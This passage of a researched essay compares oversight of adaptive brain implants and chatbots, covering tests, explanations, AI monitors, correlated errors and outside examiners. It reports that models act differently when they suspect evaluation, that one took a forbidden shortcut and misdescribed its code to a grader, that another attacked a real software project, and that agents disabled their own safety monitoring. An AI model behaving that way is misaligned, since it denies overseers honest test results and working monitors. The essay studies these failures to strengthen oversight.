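Systems that learn during use are even harder to check, because there is no fixed version to test. Marks and colleagues describe a more manageable arrangement, in which researchers use data from many implants to improve the control rule and then send it to the devices. Each new rule can be tested before it reaches a patient. A device that rewrote its own rule overnight would need tight limits and frequent checks instead.

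### Why a system may pass the test and fail in use

A test predicts how a system will perform in use only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use in the ways that matter. In Busch and colleagues' study, thresholds based on a short recording in the clinic left one patient undertreated at home, though nobody intended to mislead.

Volkswagen misled people on purpose. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests. The software did this by checking things such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

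Volkswagen's fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. Attestation would not have exposed it, because the cars were running the software that Volkswagen had installed, and more laboratory tests would not have helped either.

AI models can recognise that they are being tested without being programmed to do so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure does not show how often this suspicion changed what the model did.

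Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked for such changes in six models at OpenAI. They compared the models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real ones, according to Infobae. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, unlike the Volkswagens, which did better when tested.

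The likely reason is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that it concerned warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, which gave them a reason to distrust the warning. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test situations matched the real ones only approximately, and all six models came from one company.

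peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports the opposite effect in a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task offered the model a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. After the experimenter added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative. It may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line gave away what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a test.

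A safety score can therefore be too high or too low, and developers can't correct the error without knowing its direction. More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also warns that even simulations built from real conversations can contain inconsistencies that reveal the test. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Some monitors try to detect when a model recognises a test by reading its internal activity.

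The same problem affects tests for flattery. If a tester submits a good chapter and a deliberately spoiled one, a chatbot that recognises the test may assess both candidly and still flatter the novelist. Testers can compare the test results with a sample of real conversations, checked with the users' consent, which is the closest equivalent of driving the car on the road. Present adaptive implants are simpler in this respect, because a rule that compares beta power with two thresholds can't distinguish a test from ordinary use.

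### What people need explained

An explanation of why a system acted can expose a fault before it causes a failure that testers would count. Schopp, D’Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, argue that different people need different explanations of closed-loop neurotechnology:

| Who | What they need | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | The signals behind a recommendation, its likely benefit and side effects, and how uncertain it is | Deciding whether to accept it |
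| Patients | The state of the treatment in plain language, a short reason for it, and whether a person or a machine decided | Giving consent, and switching the device off |
| Developers | The input data, the model's parameters, and the cases in which clinicians disagreed with it | Finding and reproducing errors |
| Regulators | Documentation of the model, its training data and its performance | Checking compliance and investigating harm |

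The best evidence is about clinicians. Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 of them for the 2025 study. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or number of layers. Eleven were concerned about what the system would do, including its safety and benefit to patients. Four wanted to know whether the training data represented patients like their own. Only three asked, unprompted, for formal explanation methods, such as a ranking of the factors behind a prediction.

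Patients' needs are less certain. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues write that patients want more explanation than clinicians do, because opaque AI seems to threaten their autonomy and informed consent. But the article they cite is about whether AI should be explainable to clinicians. One interviewed clinician thought the AI and its training data were irrelevant to 99.9% of patients, but this also isn't evidence from patients themselves.

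*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) included patients on a panel with clinicians, developers and other staff at Geneva University Hospitals. The panel rated several scenarios before and after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do. The ratings moved by at most a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and the participants' concerns remained. The group was small and self-selected, and the scenarios concerned clinical AI in general.

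In *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026) reviewed 161 studies of closed-loop systems and found that only 14 used an explicit explanation method. They excluded simple threshold rules, so their findings do not cover the adaptive stimulators now in ordinary use.

### Explanations that satisfy and explanations that are faithful

An explanation is satisfying if it makes sense to people and helps them act, and faithful if it describes what really produced the output. Researchers often measure only satisfaction. The questionnaires in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) include items on whether users were satisfied with the information and whether it would help them justify a decision to patients and colleagues. A plausible but false explanation could score well on both.

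One of the interviewed clinicians described the reverse case, in which a model relied on a hormone level to make its predictions. This pleased the data scientist, but the clinician thought it was "complete nonsense". The hormone level was really a sign that the patient was taking a drug given only to the very sick. The explanation was unsatisfying because it accurately showed what the model relied on, and it revealed a fault that a more plausible explanation would have hidden. Clinicians in the same study tended to trust recommendations that agreed with their gut feeling. That would have helped here, but it also makes it easy to miss errors that sound right.

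SHAP, one of the methods in the review, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose a model recommends 2.0 mA when it has no information about a patient's present state. Beta power alone raises this to 2.3, movement alone to 2.1, and the two together to 2.6. Beta power adds 0.3 if the model receives it first and 0.5 if second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Movement adds 0.1 if first and 0.3 if second, so its share is 0.2. The shares add up to the whole increase of 0.6. They show how the model uses its inputs but don't show what causes the patient's symptoms, so SHAP would have given the hormone its full share of the credit.

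AI models that explain themselves in words can satisfy a reader even more easily. When peralice checked runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had described numbers slightly different from those in its code, which at first made the grader look mistaken. AISI found a related problem in an earlier model, Mythos 5, which had attacked a real software project during a security test. In replays of the test, the model often argued that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) judged its justifications invalid in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

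An engineer can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the stated cause and checking whether the output changes. If a clinic's dashboard lists beta power as the cause of a rise in current, the engineer can replay the recording with lower beta power, and the rise should disappear. This test is almost trivial for today's adaptive implants because the threshold rule fully explains each change in current, but the rule can't explain whether the beta power came from the disease or from movement noise.

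More complex models will need a different method. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues suggest pairing an opaque model with a simpler one that imitates it and that people can understand. The imitation has to be very accurate. If a device makes one decision every second and the simpler model matches 99% of them, it will still differ from the device on 864 decisions a day, and those are likely to include the unusual ones that a clinician most wants to understand.

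They also propose a dashboard on which clinicians label the AI's recommendations "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and they would use these labels to improve the model. The labels would help catch errors like the one involving the hormone, but training on them would also reward recommendations for sounding plausible, much as thumbs-up ratings rewarded ChatGPT for flattery. It would be safer to train the model on measured results, such as movement scores, and use the labels only to find cases that need investigation.

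## Using a second AI as the monitor

Tests before release and explanations afterwards don't cover the system while it is running. An implant that decides once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, more than any clinician could watch. Chatbots are hard to monitor because they have so many users. Sharma and colleagues assumed 100 million conversations a day, and at that volume, checking every one would take half a million reviewers reading 200 each.

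In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim draws the usual conclusion that one AI should watch another, while people set the rules and remain accountable. Kazim runs a company that sells AI governance software, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His examples, such as fraud detection, involve much faster decisions than an implant makes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, agree that some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, act too quickly for a person to intervene. An adaptive stimulator usually takes minutes to change its current, so a person could often react in time, but nobody can keep watching day and night.

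The other reason to use a program as the monitor is that it may be unaffected by the system's influence on the patient. Electrical current that makes a patient manic has no effect on software running at the clinic. This advantage is smaller with chatbots, because a monitor that is a language model reads the same words that persuaded the user, and those words may sway its output too.

### What the monitor reads and who gets the alarm

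*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, describes "watchdog" models that check a system's inputs and outputs. An input watchdog blocks dangerous requests. An output watchdog can either block a bad action before it happens or shut the system down afterward.

A late shutdown can still limit an insulin overdose, because insulin takes time to work, but it can't undo the effect of a persuasive reply that the user has already read. A chatbot's monitor therefore has to check each reply before the user sees it, or some harmful replies will get through.

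The table shows what monitors for the two kinds of system might look like.

| | Adaptive stimulator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Brain signal, current and settings, ideally with movement data from a separate sensor | User's messages, chatbot's replies, and the model's written reasoning or internal activity |
| Outputs | A score for how abnormal the past hour was | A score for how likely a reply is to distort the user's judgement |
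| Can do alone | Switch the implant to its fallback setting | Hold back the reply |
| Alerts | Clinic, patient, trusted person | Company's safety staff, perhaps the user |

Somebody has to choose the score that sets off the alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Who receives the alarm matters as much, and any alarm that goes to the patient should also go to a second person.

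Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring the whole arrangement as coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose a monitor reads 80% of conversations and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, and staff correct half of those. The company then corrects 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%, of the harmful conversations. A perfect detector would raise this only to 40%, while enough staff to correct every flagged conversation would raise it to 72%.

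### When two monitors miss the same fault

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they share data, design or training, they will tend to miss the same faults. The correlation ρ measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. When each monitor misses a share p, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

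The first term is the result if mistakes are independent, and the second is the amount that shared mistakes add. At a correlation of 0.5, the total is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Real AI systems can be closer to the middle row than the top one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives nearly the same ratio. With an error rate of 8%, two judges with this correlation would both be wrong in 4.8% of cases,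 compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group of n judges is equivalent to, using n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges. The three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving five smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download) two styles of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5. The estimate measures how much statistical evidence a vote contains and does not predict the vote's accuracy. The judges were choosing between two answers, which is a different task from spotting a fault, so a company would need to measure the correlation between its own monitors.

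Buying the second monitor from another company may not help much. In the same tests, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while Google's Gemini models had 0.40 with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger benefit from switching, since models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared substantially more errors. Both papers report that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which makes it harder to find two monitors that are both accurate and independent.

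### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful events are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million events:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

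Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

If the monitor scored a patient's implant every hour, it would raise a false alarm about every four days, while a real fault would occur about once in 14 months. By then the patient or clinic might have stopped taking the alarms seriously. Manheim and Homewood list this alert fatigue among the ways oversight of hospital infusion pumps can fail, even though the pumps have fixed dose ranges and people watch them continuously.

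A larger share of alarms is real when the problem is more common. If a monitor with the same error rates looked for the 0.076% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, about 1 alarm in 16 would be real. But at 100 million conversations a day, the monitor would raise more than a million alarms daily.

A second monitor can reduce false alarms if the alarm goes off only when both monitors detect a fault, but this also depends on their errors being independent. The next table gives the results for a million events, with the same correlation applied to missed faults and false alarms.

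| Arrangement | Harmful events caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either of two, independent | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Either of two, correlation 0.5 | 94.5 | 14,949 | 0.6% |
| Both of two, independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both of two, correlation 0.5 | 85.5 | 5,049 | 1.7% |

Requiring two independent monitors to agree turns nearly useless alarms into ones a clinic could follow up, but nine more faults are missed. If the two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, most of that gain disappears, so the second check should use different information where possible. If a program that reads the implant's recordings raises an alarm, a finger-tapping test is a better way to confirm it than another program reading the same recordings.

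### The argument that nobody can fully monitor advanced AI

Better monitors would still need checking, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no monitoring of advanced AI can be complete. His first reason is that people cannot predict everything such AI will do. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn. He also offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. If they could, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition.

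Applied to monitoring, the argument is that nobody can list in advance every harmful thing such a system might do, so no monitor can look for all of them. A monitor intelligent enough to follow everything the system does would be just as hard to understand and would need a monitor of its own, which leads back to the regress of checkers.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is probably right if "fully" means catching every fault, but no monitor of a complex system meets that standard. He accepts that unpredictability does not rule out statistical analysis that does better than chance. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility proofs, he and Mario Brcic note that the proof of AI's uncontrollability holds "under degenerate conditions", meaning special cases. They also question how the proof of unpredictability defines "superhuman". *Safety Cases* makes the more moderate claim that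 sufficiently superhuman systems will probably be difficult to monitor.

The argument is stronger against adding reviewers who don't add understanding. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who slip up from reviewers who don't know enough to recognise a certain kind of fault. More review can correct slips, but it can't make up for knowledge that every reviewer lacks.

If each monitor in a chain missed 10% of faults independently of the others, three in a row would miss only one fault in 1,000, and there would be little need for a fourth. But if half of each monitor's misses were faults that all the monitors miss, two monitors would miss about 5.3% of faults, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

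### Whether a monitor can be simpler

One reply to Yampolskiy is that a monitor doesn't have to predict what a system will do, or be as capable as the system. A short program can check that every chess move is legal without being able to play well. A safety limit on an implant's current works the same way. The chain of monitors can then stop at a program simple enough for people to understand completely.

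This works when a simple rule describes the harm. No such rule separates flattery from deserved praise, so a monitor for flattery has to interpret language, and making it cheaper may not make it independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster programs called decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when given instructions meant to prevent those errors. Shared training, unstated grading conventions, or disagreement among the human raters could explain this. In the last two cases, some of the errors may not be real errors.

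Hossain and colleagues had more encouraging results from pairing strong judges with weak ones. Their open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time when they compared two answers directly, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. If these figures carried over to monitoring, a strong and a weak monitor together would miss about 3.6% of faults, compared with 4.8% for two strong ones. So a weak monitor could be the better one to add to a strong monitor, although it would raise many more false alarms.

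Majority voting is another way to use the weak judges, but its results were mixed. A group of six leading and five open-weight models scored higher than the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok on one dataset (71% to 68%) and lower on the other (91.5% to 93.3%).

### Guards who watch one another

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) Nobel Prize lecture in economics, traces the question to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the men guarding his wife. Plato had been more hopeful. In the *Republic*, one speaker says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard, but he is agreeing with Socrates that guardians must never get drunk. A patient can't promise to stay similarly clear-headed if his implant can make him manic.

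Hurwicz takes Juvenal's worry seriously but denies that it leads to an endless line of guards. Three guards can form a circle. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. The circle works only if being watched makes each guard behave honestly.

Three AI monitors could check one another, but this works only if each can detect the others' faults. If they all accept a certain kind of flattery as good advice, each will approve the others' mistakes. Adding a different kind of check would help more than adding another AI. For example, a clinician could review a random sample of the events that all three monitors passed as harmless, since those events would never trigger an alarm.

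Guards can also share an interest in ignoring misconduct. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Supervision did nothing to stop the bribery, which ended only when senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. Those officials may have acted from ambition, since the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame, but the result was honest enforcement.

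Operators can test AI monitors in a similar way by planting known faults. A clinic could mix old recordings in which the current was stuck with ordinary ones, then count how many of the faulty ones its monitor flagged. Running the same test on two monitors would also show how often both miss the same fault, which is the figure needed for the formula. The test only covers faults that somebody thought to plant, and the results may be distorted if the monitor is an advanced model that can recognize when it is being tested.

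### Where the chain can end

Hurwicz describes several ways a chain of guards can end. Some rules need no guard because a device enforces them, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some guards, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest by conviction and are powerful or respected enough to correct others. He thinks such people may be rare but do exist.

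The chain can also end with people who bear the consequences. Suppose the guards are corrupt, and so are the elected officials who supervise them. Voters can still remove the officials, and have reason to, because they suffer when the law fails to protect them. The next officials may then behave well simply to keep their jobs. No one has to watch the voters for this to work.

The patients and users who bear the consequences of implants and chatbots are also the people whose judgement the system may have changed. Voters who suffer from corruption usually resent it, but the users in Sharma and colleagues' data gave above-average ratings to conversations that had led them into false beliefs. An individual user is therefore a poor choice of final monitor.

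A group of people is a better candidate, if it includes some whom the system has not influenced. Relatives live with the results of a patient's treatment, and people deciding whether to have an implant have a stake in its safety. The group would need access to the monitor's record of missed faults and the power to have the system changed or withdrawn. Hurwicz's voters have both an incentive and the power to act, while a patient panel that could only give advice would have only the incentive.

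His argument about incentives also applies more to the companies than to their software, since a program has no career or reputation to protect. The penalty for hiding a missed fault should therefore fall on the company and exceed what the company would save by hiding it. Whether outside examiners can be independent enough to impose such penalties is a separate question.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

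Most monitors for language models read the model's replies and its written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic worries this will work less well as models improve, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

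The alternative is to read the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to turn them into words:

1. A translator, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
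2. A second, shortened copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry real information about them.

The descriptions have helped researchers find faults they could then confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The descriptions also revealed cases in which the model seemed to treat a situation as a test without saying so.

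It might also help detect the targeting of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues produced in their chatbot. The translated activations can include traits the model has inferred about the user, such as gender or occupation. A monitor might therefore detect that a model had classed someone as easily swayed before the model acted on this, though nobody has shown that a monitor can do so. Such a monitor would also be collecting sensitive information about users.

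The method has important weaknesses as a safeguard. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the descriptions leave out much of the detail. They can also include false details. When a text mentioned a dynasty, the description might name a king who did not appear in it. Claims that recur across neighbouring words are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. Because the translator begins as a copy of the model it describes, it may share that model's blind spots.

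By December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors on deployed models, using tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A secondary role seems right for them, since they can catch faults that the written reasoning conceals, but a clean result proves little.

A monitor also has to stay switched on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The monitored system should therefore have no permission to change its monitor, and somebody should get an alert whenever the monitor stops reporting.

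### When the monitor talks to the person

If a monitor tells a novelist that a chatbot has been flattering her for a month, she may start to doubt praise that she deserved. She may also trust the chatbot more on days when the monitor raises no alarm, although the monitor may have missed the flattery. Her doubts may not protect her, since the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not reliably reduce a chatbot's influence.

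With an implant, the message could do more harm. A patient recovering from depression who reads that his mood is "abnormally high" may distrust an ordinary good day, or even ask to change a treatment that was working. At the false-alarm rates worked out above, most such messages would be wrong.

The risk grows if the monitor can hold a conversation with the person, because it can then affect what they believe, like the chatbot it is supposed to check. If its maker also trains it on user approval, it may learn to tell people that their chatbot is right, so someone would have to check the monitor for sycophancy too.

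A monitor that can send only a few fixed messages avoids most of these problems. Clinicians and patients can read every message before the system is used and remove any that are frightening or misleading, which nobody could do for everything a conversational model might write. For example, the monitor could send "The current has been at its upper limit for six hours. Please call the clinic." This tells the patient what happened and what to do, without interpreting his mood. The monitor can also send the message to the clinic, where a person can answer his questions.

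Even fixed messages influence users somewhat, and developers can measure the effect. They could give the monitor to a random group of users, then compare how well people with and without it judge their own work or conflicts. Judging the monitor by whether users like it would repeat OpenAI's mistake with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

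## Outside examiners and what makes them independent

A penalty for hiding a missed fault works only if somebody outside the company can find the fault. Several kinds of examiner already review implants, and a newer kind reviews general AI models such as those behind chatbots. These examiners differ greatly in what they see and what they can force a company to do.

| Examiner | What it sees | When it looks | Who pays | What it can compel |
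|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Study plan, consent form, reports of unexpected harm | Before a study, then usually once a year | Hospital or university; commercial committees charge the sponsor | Can refuse, change or halt the study |
| Data monitoring board | A trial's interim results, by treatment group | At set points during the trial | The trial's sponsor | Usually nothing; it advises the sponsor |
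| Device regulator, such as the FDA | Manufacturer's application, factory records, incident reports | Before sale, then at inspections or after reports | Taxes and manufacturers' fees | Can refuse or withdraw approval, require studies, order a recall |
| European notified body | Technical documents, quality system | Before sale, then at yearly audits | The manufacturer, which also chooses it | Can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |
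| Treating clinician | The patient and the device's recordings | At clinic visits | Health service, insurer or patient | One patient's settings; nothing from the manufacturer |
| Auditor of AI models | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Around a release, or for an agreed period | Donors or the developer | Usually nothing |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a European Union country authorises to check products before sale. A data monitoring board is a small group of doctors and statisticians who review a trial's results while the trial is still running.

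The examiners who know the most about the patients have the least power over the manufacturer. A monitoring board might notice that patients on active stimulation are becoming more impulsive than those on sham stimulation, but the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. The regulator can take a device off the market, but it works mainly from documents the manufacturer prepared.

Scrutiny also drops after approval. Ethics committees and monitoring boards oversee studies, so they have no role when a surgeon implants an approved device in a patient outside a study. After that, the clinician checks the device most often, and may be the same person who recommended and programmed it.

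### Five questions about independence

People call an examiner independent for several different reasons, and it helps to check each one separately:

- Who appoints the examiner, and can the developer replace it?
- Would an unwelcome finding cost the examiner money?
- Can the examiner see the system, its data and the people who built it?
- Can the developer block or edit what the examiner publishes?
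- Can the examiner take the system out of use?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the other two requirements on Anthropic's list are sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise is a sensible addition, since even an independent examiner is of little use if they can't recognise a failed test. But the list does not include appointment by someone other than the developer, or the power to stop anything.

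Manufacturers choose and pay Europe's notified bodies, which weakens these examiners' independence. The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. Payment may not have been the main problem, since an examiner not paid by the company could also have missed the silicone if it announced every visit. European rules now require some unannounced audits.

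### What ethics approval leaves out

An ethics committee must approve a trial of an implant, but its approval doesn't mean anyone will study how the device affects the patient's sense of self. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues reviewed 66 studies published between 2000 and November 2023. Twenty were on deep brain stimulation, 18 on responsive implants for epilepsy, 21 on stimulation of the vagus nerve in the neck, and seven on other systems such as a prosthetic arm.

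Only one of the 66 included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. When the others used ethical language, they mostly recorded that a committee had approved the study or that the researchers had followed the rules. The table shows how many dealt with specific issues, whether or not they called them ethical.

| What the study reported or examined | Studies, of 66 |
|---|---|
| Adverse effects | 56 |
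| Accounts from patients or families | 41 |
| Memory | 17 |
| Quality of life after treatment | 15 |
| Quality of life before treatment | 9 |
| Patients' privacy, specifically | 6 |
| How patients reached their decision to consent | 5 |
| Effects on core aspects of identity | 0 |

Three studies reported that patients did not notice the system, and three others reported that patients could tell when it was on. Another reported collecting no data on whether patients were aware of the stimulation.

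These figures describe published articles, and a committee may have discussed a great deal that never reached a journal. Research teams also publish ethical work separately, as Muñoz and colleagues did with their interviews. The 66 articles overlap, too: three of the epilepsy papers appear to describe the same 256 patients. Only one study involved people with a psychiatric illness, so the sample contains few of the trials in which questions of identity would be most pressing. (The article also states that its first author both selected the studies and verified the selection, which may be a slip.)

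Even so, the 17 studies of memory show that researchers can look for mental effects when they have a test for them. An ethics committee could require researchers in every closed-loop trial to measure quality of life before and after treatment, and to ask patients whether they can tell when the device acts. Both steps are cheap, and the committee already has the power to require them.

### A fast approval in China

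In March 2026 China's device regulator approved NEO, a brain-computer interface made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, for people with spinal cord injuries. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes it as the world's first invasive interface for movement approved for routine use. A coin-sized implant with eight sensors sits on the membrane around the brain. It decodes the patient's signals and drives an air-powered glove, which restores some hand movement.

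China reviews innovative devices through a special procedure, which took 180 days on average in 2024, about half the standard time. Dhawan puts the equivalent American route at just over 300 days in the best case. Both figures are averages over many devices, so they don't show how long NEO's review took, and speed is weak evidence of rigour. The Chinese procedure gives a device priority in testing and evaluation, while the American "breakthrough" designation gives a company more meetings with senior reviewers but leaves the standard of evidence unchanged. To compare rigour fairly, we would need to know the number of patients studied, the length of follow-up and any conditions attached to approval.

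The special procedure raises a question of independence. An applicant must hold a Chinese patent on the device's core mechanism, and the government regards brain-computer interfaces as a way to strengthen the country's own device industry. The state therefore promotes the industry whose products it examines. The FDA has a milder form of the same problem, because it relies partly on manufacturers' fees and negotiates review-time targets with the industry.

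The greater difference was in payment, which largely determines whether hospitals adopt an implant. China's health insurance agency assigned NEO a billing code within 48 hours of approval, because it had drawn up price categories for such devices a year earlier. American agencies usually decide on payment after approval, through a separate process, although they have since announced a plan to coordinate the two decisions for some devices.

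Neither country's approval process settles who controls the brain data, how long a company may keep it or whether the company may use it to train AI. Dhawan points out that a single signature at implantation typically covers treatment, research and commercial use, and proposes separate consents that patients can later withdraw.

Rapid adoption makes surveillance more important, since a small trial will miss rare harms. Billing records could help by showing roughly how many people have the device. Twenty reports of a fault suggest a much higher fault rate among 200 users than among 20,000.

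### How an incident reaches a regulator

Surveillance after approval takes two forms. A regulator can require the manufacturer to follow a group of patients, which gives good evidence about whatever the study measures. For everything else, it mostly waits for reports. In the United States, a report about an implant usually travels like this:

1. The patient or a relative notices a problem and tells the clinic.
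2. The clinician suspects the device and tells the manufacturer or the FDA. Individual clinicians report voluntarily, but hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.
3. The manufacturer decides whether the event counts. It does if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one next time.
4. If it counts, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to report it to the FDA, which looks for patterns across reports.

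European deadlines are shorter: 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health.

An effect that the patient can't notice may never be reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new implant setting makes 1,000 patients somewhat reckless. Three hundred of them notice, or have a relative who does, and 100 mention it at the clinic. Clinicians suspect the implant in 30 cases and report ten. The regulator then has ten reports, perhaps spread over two years, of behaviour that Parkinson's drugs can also cause, so nothing about them would look urgent.

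An effect that people notice can still fail at the third step. American rules define a serious injury as one that threatens life, permanently damages the body or needs treatment to prevent such damage. If a man gambles away his savings after a change of settings, his loss may not meet any part of that definition, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does.

Reports also can't show what caused an event. Haag and colleagues describe a long-term study of epilepsy implants in which 9.8% of participants had adverse events related to suicidality, including suicidal thoughts. Most of these participants had a history of depression. An earlier randomised trial had found no significant difference in such events between active and sham stimulation. Without that comparison, nobody could tell from the reports whether the implant had increased the risk of these events.

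Someone therefore has to look for subtle effects on judgement. A registry could send each patient and a chosen relative the same short questionnaire before surgery and every year afterwards, and an organisation other than the manufacturer could analyse the answers. This would catch some changes that neither the patient nor the relative would think to report.

Chatbot users mostly complain to the company itself, often by pressing a thumbs-down button. They have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold, so their complaints miss much the same faults as complaints to a device regulator do.

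### Auditors who need the developer's permission

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has the deepest access to AI companies of any auditor. METR says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests.

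METR's funding is fairly independent, but its access depends on AI companies. It had few rights in its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that nobody should regard METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because those projects were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements. The terms have since improved, though unevenly.

| | METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 |
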